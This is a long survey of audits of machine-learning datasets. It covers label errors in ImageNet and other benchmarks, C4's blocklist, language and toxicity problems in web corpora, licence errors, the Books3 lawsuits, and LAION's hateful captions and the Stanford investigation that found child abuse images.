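To measure the precision and recall of confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10's training set. The standard version of the method found 86–88% of the changed labels, and 67–70% of its flags were correct. Real mistakes are probably harder to find, because they tend to occur on images that confuse both people and models. Of 500 flagged ImageNet training images sampled, 58% had some problem, including images with several objects or overlapping classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

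### Ten test sets and a crowd of reviewers

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten of the most cited public datasets, six of images, three of text and one of sound. They used the table to estimate how many labels were wrong and flagged that many items, starting with those where the model's score for another label most exceeded its score for the given one. Then they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check the flagged items. Five workers saw each item next to clear examples of the given class and the class the model predicted, and chose the given label, the predicted label, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. The checking cost $1,623.

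| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Share of checked flags confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |
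| 20news (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only random samples of 2,500 and 1,000 flags, and the error rates are extrapolated from those samples. Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of flags, and the average error rate was 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because nobody had checked the items that the program did not flag. Two of the three researchers listed Cleanlab, an organisation named after the software, as an affiliation, so they had an interest in finding many errors. But the team put the errors in an online gallery, where anyone can judge them.

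The 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet include several kinds of problem. The workers agreed on a replacement label for only 1,428 images. In another 597, they saw both the labeled object and the one the model predicted, so the official label was incomplete but not false. They chose neither label for 293 images and reached no majority on 598.

To find out how much the program had missed, experts reviewed one flagged image (where there was one) and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the program had left 89% of the validation set unflagged, most of the errors must be among the unflagged images. The experts' figures imply that the program caught only about 24% of the errors. Northcutt and colleagues raised their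 estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

Much of that 20% again consists of pictures with two valid labels. If those are left out, the experts' figures suggest the official label is wrong for about 9% of the validation images, not far from the 12% that Volkov and colleagues later found.

### New labels for ImageNet

Beyer and colleagues, who worked at Google and DeepMind, had already relabelled ImageNet's validation set in 2020, using models to propose labels and people to choose among them. Five experts first labelled 256 images by hand, and a group of six models proposed 97% of the labels the experts had accepted. The official label stayed wherever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images. Five crowd workers reviewed each of these images, answering yes, no or maybe to up to eight possible labels shown together. ImageNet's original workers, who saw only one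 label at a time, had accepted a feather boa as a "quill".

The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. It leaves out the other 3,163 images because no label got enough support. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's labels. By this measure the official labels score 90.02%, slightly below Noisy Student at 90.55% and BiT-L at 90.54%. BiT-L had an advantage because it was one of the six models that proposed the labels, but the advantage was probably small, since Noisy Student was not one of the six and did just as well.

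ReaL is weakest on animals. Crowd workers often could not tell similar species apart, so for images with an official animal label, Beyer and colleagues counted that label as a sixth vote. But the official labels for some animals are often wrong. For the 2024 survey, Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The official label was correct for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Only one image in the last class is correct, and 80% show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own.

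By 2022 the best models were making so few mistakes that people could look at every one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed a large Google model's mistakes on 20,000 validation images. An earlier team had already collected several valid labels per image. The model scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers examined these, searched the web for images and debated their disagreements. In one case they accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding photographs of its taxis. They concluded that 298 of the 676 (44%) were correct, unclear or caused by the official label. That left 378 real mistakes and raised the score to 97.9%.

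The new score is probably a little too high. The reviewers could see the model's answers and its confidence in them, which may have swayed their judgment. They also examined only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any case where the model repeated a wrong official label, and their corrections could hardly lower the score. About 41% of the remaining mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the classes, such as labeling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues published 68 images on which several top models made such mistakes, as a small test that future models should pass almost perfectly.

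These corrections often conflict. Of the validation images, 57.2% had been checked by more than one of the studies that Kisel and colleagues compared. The studies agreed on 33% of the whole set, so they disagreed on about two in five of the images they had in common. Each team had its own rules for ambiguous classes, and some searched harder for extra objects than others. ReaL gives several labels to 14.9% of images, while ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, gives several to 33.3%. Volkov's annotators first tried to label everything visible, but what they found depended on how far they zoomed in, so they settled on labelling the objects that stand out at first sight.

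### The official labels stayed

None of this work replaced the official labels. Volkov and colleagues write that researchers still mostly use the 2012 labels. Researchers who want better labels can choose from ReaL, the 20,000-image set that Vasudevan's team updated, the corrections by Northcutt's team and, since August 2026, ReImageNet. ReImageNet covers every validation image and marks where each object is, but its annotators were still making a second pass when it was released. None of the four corrects the training set.

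The main argument for leaving the labels alone is that changing them would prevent comparison between current results and more than a decade of published scores. Kisel and colleagues accept that every repair makes the labels more accurate but reduces comparability, and they expect several versions of the labels to coexist. Researchers could then still compare new results with old ones, but they could also report only the version that gives them the better score.

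### Do the rankings survive correction?

A common reply to these audits is that wrong labels lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stays the same. Northcutt and colleagues tested this with 34 ImageNet models and found the ranking largely unchanged after they corrected or removed the confirmed errors. Similarly, among the 29 models for which Beyer and colleagues published scores, only two pairs change places under the ReaL labels, and the official scores within each pair were less than half a point apart.

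The size of the gaps between models is less stable. In the weaker half of Beyer's models, an extra point of official accuracy came with an extra 0.86 points on the new labels, compared with 0.51 in the stronger half. Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L fell from 0.83 points to 0.01. So correcting the labels seldom reversed an improvement, but it made many later ones look smaller.

Northcutt's team also reported a reversal in model rankings on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. People often cite this result without mentioning that the test used only those images. On the old, wrong labels, a large model called NASNet came first of 34 and a small one called ResNet-18 came last. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first, with 82% accuracy, and NASNet came 29th, with 66%. The larger model had apparently learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's systematic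 mistakes.

These images make up only 2.9% of the test set (excluding those whose correct label remained unclear), too few to affect the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues therefore simulated a higher share of mislabelled images by randomly removing correctly labelled ones. They report that once the share reaches about 9%, ResNet-18 scores higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Someone choosing between the two by scores on the uncorrected labels would still pick ResNet-50.

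The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with the models' scores. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the relabelled images but trails by about six on the full official test (roughly 70% against 76%). By the paper's formula, the two models would tie only if relabelled images made up about 40% of the test. Model size is also a doubtful explanation for ResNet-18's lead. Two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small model, ranked 32nd and 33rd on the corrected labels, while two copies of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked 2nd and 28th. Northcutt's team had used a ResNet-50 to pick the images and suggest the new labels, which may have favoured models that behave like it. The team also reported that a small model overtakes a larger one on CIFAR-10, but only 18 images there had an agreed new label.

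Later papers have overstated this result. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that even small fractions of wrong labels "can substantially distort model rankings". Northcutt's team had found no such distortion in the test sets at their actual error rates.

The ranking is less stable when the models learned in different ways. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the official labels and on their own, leaving out images that show no ImageNet class:

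| Model | Official labels | New labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | stays 1st |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | stays 2nd |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | 3rd to 5th |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 4th to 3rd |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 5th to 7th |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 6th to 4th |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | 7th to 6th |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | stays 8th |
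| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | stays 9th |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | stays 10th |

The top two and bottom three models keep their ranks, but the five in between all move. The three SigLIP models, which learned from pictures and their captions, rise past EffNetV2 or DINOv3, which rely more on ImageNet's own training labels. The general-purpose chatbot models at the bottom gain the most, five or six points each. This is probably because a model trained on ImageNet's labels also learns the labeling habits of the dataset's builders, which raises its score on the official labels. Some of the shift may come from the new labels, because the annotators could see suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same general type as SigLIP, and later from chatbot models.

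## Web text and books, 2021–2026: languages, harmful content and missing licences

Auditors of a text corpus, a large collection of text for training language models, check which web pages the builders kept and which they threw out. They also check what language the text is actually in, how much of it is harmful and whether anyone gave permission to use it. Web text has no labels to check against pictures, as image datasets do.

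### What C4's filters removed

Each of the usual steps for cleaning a web crawl can create faults. A program labels the language of each page or line, and mislabelled text ends up in another language's corpus. Blocklists match words without regard to context. Deduplication usually keeps one copy of a repeated passage, even if the passage should not be in the dataset, as with a benchmark's answers.

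Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 crawl. They published the scripts but not the corpus, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released a downloadable copy and examined its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The website that contributed the most text was Google's patent search. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so some of the English text is probably machine-translated. Just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted about 3% as many pages as the US. For several benchmarks that ask a model to write a summary or description, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers appeared word for word in C4.

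The crawl had 1.1 billion pages in English. Filters for short pages, unfinished sentences and placeholder text cut that to 395 million, and the blocklist cut it to 365 million. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages left by the earlier filters, but 21% of the text. The removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, probably because a longer page is more likely to include a listed word, whatever its subject.

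The word list used to remove pages was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

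The most quoted result is that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These figures depend on a program that guesses a text's dialect. The program was trained on tweets and may be unreliable on web pages. The blocklist also includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and if the program treats that word as a sign of African American English, the 42% is partly circular. African American English accounts for only 0.07% of the pages in C4, so the blocklist removed about 185,000 pages of it. Without the blocklist, it would still have made up only about 0.1% of the corpus.

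Dodge and colleagues advised dataset builders not to use blocklists and released a version of C4 without one. The standard version kept its blocklist, and mC4, Google's multilingual counterpart, uses a list from the same source.

### Corpora with almost no usable text

Language detection errors do the most damage to corpora for languages with little text online. Suppose a crawl has 100 million lines of English and 10,000 lines of Lingala, a language of central Africa, and the detector labels 99.9% of the English lines correctly but the rest as Lingala. The Lingala corpus would then receive 100,000 lines of English, ten times as many as it has of Lingala.

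To find out how common this was, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked 205 single-language or language-pair corpora from five public datasets for *Quality at a Glance* (2021). OSCAR and mC4 consist of ordinary text, while the other three datasets pair sentences with their translations, for training translation programs. The 51 volunteers spoke about 70 languages between them and had instructions to be lenient. They took 100 random lines from each corpus, or all of them if there were fewer, and one person marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for pairs, a wrong translation. This was only partly an outside audit, since the team included makers of OSCAR and several Google employees.

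| Dataset | Corpora checked | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Corpora under 50% correct | Corpora with no correct lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (pairs) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl (pairs) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix (pairs) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |

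Less than half the text was usable in 87 of the 205 corpora, and 15 of those had no correct lines in the sample. A corpus with no correct lines in a sample of 100 could still be up to about 3% usable. The team deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the share of bad corpora in the full datasets is probably lower.

The two columns of averages help explain why nobody had reported this earlier. Eight large languages make up over 63% of mC4, and their text is almost perfect, so anyone who sampled the dataset as a whole would have found few problems. The builders had also tested their datasets mainly on large languages.

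Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, which the language detector had not been trained to recognise. In another dataset, JW300, 48 corpora labelled with sign-language codes contained ordinary text, mostly English or Spanish. WikiMatrix paired many sentences that looked alike but stated different facts. One English sentence named Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, and its Dutch "translation" named Mark Rutte as the prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation program trained on such pairs may change the facts in a text.

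Finding these faults took little skill. When people who did not know a language rechecked some of the CCAligned samples, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Repairing a corpus is harder. A better language detector raised the correct share of CCAligned's Lingala data from 8% to 80%, but it also discarded half of the good sentences and left about 3,000 lines, probably too few to train a useful model.

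The damage to finished models is harder to show. Kreutzer and colleagues compared data quality in 21 languages with the scores of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with quality, 0.66 with the amount of data and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is roughly the number of good sentences. This is consistent with bad data hurting translation, but languages with poor data may also be at a disadvantage in other ways.

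*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) presents a version of OSCAR that its maintainers designed partly to fix problems the audit had raised. A later release, OSCAR 23.01, labels suspected adult sites and lets users decide whether to remove them. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages that follows the same policy, because the available list of adult sites includes innocent ones. Its builders also attach a warning to any page where at least 10% of the characters are in the wrong script for the page's supposed language.

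### How much web text is harmful

Estimates of the amount of hate speech in Common Crawl differ more than twentyfold. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), the earliest of the main measurements, sampled 1% of the files from a late 2020 crawl and ran three hate speech detectors on the 5.8 million pages left after filtering by language. The detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages, but often not the same ones. One mostly caught racial slurs, another also caught debates about racial supremacy, and the third flagged many pornographic pages with violence against ethnic groups. Two of the detectors were trained on social media posts, and nobody measured their precision on web pages, so the actual share of pages with hate speech may differ from these percentages.

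To measure sexual content, Luccioni and Viviano counted words from a list. They found at least one on 2.4% of the pages and ten or more on 0.7%. The second figure is probably closer to the share of pornography, since a single listed word can appear on a medical page.

They also tested a popular quality filter, which uses a language model trained on text such as Wikipedia to score how unusual a page's wording is. Only 0.08% of the most Wikipedia-like third of pages had ten or more sexual words, compared with 1.98% of the least Wikipedia-like third. The filter barely affected hate speech. One detector flagged 5.8% of the most Wikipedia-like third and 5.7% of the least, presumably because people can express hatred in ordinary, grammatical prose.

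In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft separated pages that promote harm ("toxic") from pages that only discuss it ("topical"). For example, a guide to hiding an eating disorder would be toxic, while a clinic's advice on treating one would be topical. The team used GPT-4o with a detailed prompt to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. A page can belong to more than one category of harm.

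| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The paper's text also gives toxic rates of 0.45% for C4 and 0.29% for FineWeb, which don't match the totals in its table. The table is more credible because its categories add up to roughly those totals, allowing for overlap.

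By these figures, FineWeb has less than half as much sexual material as the raw crawl but almost as many toxic pages overall. Its filters remove many shopping sites and leave a higher share of pages about health, news and society. This probably raises the share of both harmful diet advice and good medical information.

The error in these numbers comes more from the classification prompt than from the sample. On 491 expert-labelled pages, the prompt had 87% precision and 79% recall for toxic pages. But about a third of those pages were toxic, far more than on the web, and the figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the non-toxic ones. At that rate, false alarms alone would exceed the 4.1% of pages it flagged in Common Crawl. It must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary pages, many of which are obviously harmless, but the paper does not measure that share. The difference between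 C4's 2.1% and FineWeb's 3.9% could therefore partly reflect how many hard-to-classify pages each contains.

Mendu and colleagues estimated that toxic hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl, while Luccioni and Viviano's detectors flagged at least 4% as hate speech. In the expert test, Mendu and colleagues' prompt missed about 39% of the toxic pages in this category, but correcting for that would raise their estimate only to about 0.3%. Most of the gap must come from different definitions of hate speech, false alarms by the older detectors and perhaps changes in the web.

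Both teams worked from samples, but Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine over an entire training dataset in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text, which the developers of a Swiss language model had filtered from FineWeb-2, FineWeb's multilingual successor. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds in German. The team had also begun to index FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages in English, but had not yet merged the parts.

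An index like this can find a rare phrase that a sample would miss, but someone still has to read the results. A search of FineWeb-Edu for "vaccines cause autism" returned both pages that make the claim and pages that refute it. A search in German for a crude phrase meaning "shut up" returned a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling mugs. The number of hits is therefore a poor measure of how much harmful text a dataset contains.

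Leaked passwords are easier to verify, because a program can test whether they still work. In February 2025 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, reported nearly 12,000 working passwords and access keys in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. Website owners had left most of them in the code of public pages. The company asked the affected services to cancel them, because removing them from the archive would still have left them exposed on the original sites.

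### Missing and wrong licences

After first training a model on web text, developers usually fine-tune it on smaller datasets of questions, instructions and good answers. These datasets often have licences, some of which forbid commercial use. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 such datasets. Legal and machine learning experts looked for the terms each dataset's creators had chosen and compared them with the terms listed for it on the popular sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

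The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to 31% by searching papers and project pages. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 datasets, but 309 of these (54%) were in the wrong category of permitted use. The auditors also classed Hugging Face's information as "too permissive" for 27% of all 1,858 datasets, but this figure includes restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence. For 122 datasets (7% of the total), the site listed commercial use as allowed when the creators had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use.

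The opposite mistake was far more common. Hugging Face showed no licence for 677 of the 856 datasets whose creators allowed commercial use, so a cautious company would have avoided data it was allowed to use. The auditors think many of the wrong entries arose because people copied the licence for a project's code, assuming it also covered the data.

Some of the auditors' categories are debatable. For example, they treated OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence, although the terms may not bind someone who received the output from a third party. Their results also rely on what creators said about their own datasets. Someone who collects other people's writing from the web can attach a permissive licence to the collection without having the right to license the writing. Mahari and colleagues published their corrections in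 a separate search tool, where developers can filter datasets by permitted use.

### Books3 and the lawsuits

Books3 shows that people whose work is in a dataset may learn little from its public documentation. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released it in 2020 so that researchers outside the big companies would have something like OpenAI's private book collections. It contained the text of about 196,000 books from Bibliotik, a pirate site. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included it in the Pile, a large public training corpus, and named Bibliotik in the documentation. In early 2023, Meta named Books3 among the training data for its first Llama model. Anyone could have known the books were pirated, but there was no convenient list of their authors and titles.

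In 2023 Alex Reisner, a writer for The Atlantic, identified books in the Books3 dataset by searching its files for ISBNs, the numbers assigned to published books, and matching them with titles. That September the magazine put about 183,000 of the books into a searchable database, and many authors found their own work there. Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had also found its members' books in Books3 and got the main host to take the dataset down that summer. Hugging Face disabled access in October. By then companies had trained models on Books3, and RedPajama, another public corpus, had included a copy. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text.

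Authors sued several companies. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled for Meta against 13 of them, finding that its use of their books was highly transformative and that they had not shown enough evidence of harm. According to Publishers Weekly, he stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked for permission to appeal. They are also pursuing a claim that Meta shared pirated books with others while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that usually uploads as it downloads.

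The largest payment so far does not cover Books3. On 20 July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each before fees. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) says the settlement covers books downloaded from two other pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. A writer whose book appears only in Books3 gets nothing from the settlement but can still sue.

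Two other cases have survived attempts to end them early. In April 2026 a judge let authors continue their suit against Databricks (Bloomberg Law, *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). A similar decision in May let authors continue a suit against Nvidia, which they accuse of training a model on a dataset that included their books (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims*, 2026). On 24 November they filed an expanded complaint, based on Nvidia's internal documents, alleging that the company's download tools also uploaded pirated books to others and that Nvidia shared 250 million pages with Adobe (Faisal, *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent*, 2026). Nvidia has argued that training on books is fair use.

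## LAION's image collections, 2021–2024: warnings, withdrawal and reissue

LAION, a German nonprofit, used Common Crawl to build two public indexes of image links for training image models, LAION-400M (late summer 2021) and LAION-5B (2022). Outsiders found pornography and racist captions in LAION-400M within weeks of its release. Nobody confirmed that LAION-5B linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) until December 2023, and by then developers had trained several well-known image generators on LAION's data.

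### How LAION built the collections

OpenAI published CLIP, the image-text model that LAION used as a filter, but not the 400 million image-caption pairs it was trained on. LAION wanted a public collection of the same size. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team dropped tiny files, very short captions and duplicates from the crawl, then scored the rest with CLIP. They set the minimum score at 0.3 after looking at examples, and about 414 million pairs passed. They also used CLIP to filter out illegal pictures and to tag others as "not safe for work" (NSFW), which mostly means pornography. Fewer than 1% of the pictures got the tag.

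For LAION-5B, the team lowered the minimum score to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. The 2.32 billion pairs with English captions are called LAION-2B-en. The work was cheap, and LAION had told donors that every $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs. About 300 small rented machines downloaded pictures in parallel, volunteers lent their own computers, and Hugging Face and Stability AI gave money and hosting space.

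About 3% of LAION-5B's pictures got the NSFW tag, but the team left them in so that researchers could study such material and users could decide what to exclude. The builders of DataComp, a later collection made in much the same way, discarded the pictures and captions their classifiers flagged, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). In the paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues call the collection unfinished. They recommend it for academic research only and advise against using it in products without careful checks.

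Developers still built products on LAION's data. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose model anyone can download, was trained on LAION-2B-en and two smaller selections of high-resolution and visually appealing images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* also lists Midjourney among the generators that used LAION data. Google trained the first version of its Imagen generator on LAION-400M and its own images.

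### What searches for ordinary words returned

LAION published a search page with LAION-400M, and users soon complained about the results. Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, who had audited 80 Million Tiny Images the year before, examined the collection with Emmanuel Kahembwe of the University of Edinburgh. They report in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) that on 12 September 2021 they searched for words with no sexual meaning, such as "big", "aunty", "Nigerian" and "Latina", and the page returned pictures from pornographic websites, including scenes of rape. Almost any word with some link to women produced similar results.

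The search page ran on CLIP, so the results might have reflected CLIP's associations more than the collection's contents. To check this, the three auditors downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 414 million pairs and selected the pairs whose captions contained one of three words. They then counted how many of these also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or address.

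| Word in the caption | Pairs | Share with one of the seven terms | Share of those that LAION had tagged as unlikely to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |

The auditors took this as evidence that LAION's tags were unreliable. The percentages may be too high, though. The paper describes a plain text search, and if that search also matched letters inside longer words, "hot" would match every address containing "photo", and some of the tags that look wrong in the table could be right. The search would also have missed pornography with an innocent caption. Its results still show that the problem did not come from the search page.

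CLIP was a poor filter because it scores only how well a caption fits a picture, and a degrading caption can fit a pornographic picture very well. CLIP also absorbed prejudices from the web data it was trained on. The auditors tested it on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The accurate caption, which called her an astronaut, scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With LAION's minimum of 0.3, the filter would have dropped the first pair and kept the second. An official portrait of Barack Obama passed with a caption claiming that he was an illegal president born in Kenya, but failed with one that called him a former president.

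The auditors wrote these captions themselves to show what could go wrong, so the examples don't measure how often it did. But OpenAI had already warned of such faults. In its own tests, CLIP put about 14% of pictures of Black people into categories such as "gorilla", "thief" or "criminal". OpenAI also wrote in the model's documentation that CLIP was for research and that untested uses could do harm.

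Schuhmann and colleagues say the audit prompted them to improve the tagging of inappropriate pictures in LAION-5B, but the new tags also relied on CLIP, and LAION kept the tagged pictures in the dataset.

Google's Imagen developers examined LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and they judged Imagen unfit for public use. Google later told 404 Media that it had never released this first version of Imagen and that no later version used LAION's data.

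### Hateful captions in a smaller and a larger set

Many developers believed that a bigger dataset would make up for bad examples, because correct captions would outweigh wrong ones. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a bigger LAION dataset was no worse than a smaller one. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and ran them through pysentimiento, a free program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aimed at a particular target or aggressive. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions for which at least one of these probabilities exceeds 0.5.

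The estimated share of captions flagged was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger, a relative increase of 15%. The paper gives a deliberately cautious figure of nearly 12%, which compares the bottom of the larger set's margin of error with the top of the smaller set's. The larger set had one extra flagged caption for about every 2,200, and at a rate of 0.344%, some 8 million of its captions would be flagged.

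The difference is too large to be chance, but size may not be the cause. LAION also lowered the minimum CLIP score for the second collection and may have drawn on worse parts of the crawl, as Birhane and colleagues suggest. Because the collections differ in several ways, comparing them cannot show which change was responsible.

The detector is another weak point. It gave a 90% probability of hate to a political headline about government money going to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call hostile but not hate speech. Nobody had measured how often it is wrong on such material, as was also true of the detectors others had run on Common Crawl's text, and false alarms could account for most of the few captions it flags. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable than either rate, since the detector probably made similar mistakes on both.

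The study also tested LAION's NSFW scores, which depend on the picture alone. The detector found likely hate in about 6% of captions on pictures that LAION's classifier rated unsafe, and in 0.24% of those on pictures it rated safe. Because most pictures were rated safe, removing the unsafe ones would still leave more than five million captions flagged as likely hate. Some of the worst captions, including some about sexual violence against women, accompanied harmless pictures. Birhane and colleagues therefore want dataset builders to filter the text as well as the pictures.

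### How Stanford checked for abuse images

LAION's staff knew by 2021 that the collections might link to CSAM. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a public chat from that year in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, said the team had tried to remove illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone told Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, about a caption that suggested abuse. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and he had removed it anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time searching for CSAM and found none.

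The AI researcher Alex Champandard took his suspicions to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online harms. David Thiel, its chief technologist, began investigating in September 2023. The first sample of links produced no matches, but he continued with a more systematic method.

Thiel's team could not lawfully look at the pictures, so Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods that did not require it. He explained how the methods fitted together in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

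The team used classifier scores to choose which links to check first. PhotoDNA, the main matching service, handled about five links a second, so checking all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years. The scores could only suggest that a picture was explicit. To find out whether it was a known abuse image, the team sent the link for hash matching to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that itself fetched the picture. PhotoDNA uses perceptual fingerprints, which still match after a picture is resized or slightly altered. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of such images in the United States, also supplied exact fingerprints, which change if any detail of the file changes, but which the team could compare with fingerprints already in LAION's metadata.

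Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such images, then examined the matches. They ruled out false alarms and noted when they could not tell a person's age. The audit team used the confirmed matches to choose more links to check. It also ran a classifier from the child safety group Thorn to find abuse images that were not yet on any list, and sent the most likely ones to the Canadian centre.

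### How many images there were

The 404 Media article quotes Thiel's report at length and gives its two main figures, 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) rounded the confirmed figure to "over 1,000". The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, gives "hundreds" because it counts only known images, meaning those already on child protection bodies' lists. The confirmed total probably also includes new images, because Thiel writes that outside parties verified many new candidates. He also concludes that a person who downloaded every picture in late 2023 would possess "thousands of illegal images".

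Some of the 2,218 suspected entries that were not confirmed may have been correctly flagged. The Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could, but some pictures were too ambiguous to classify.

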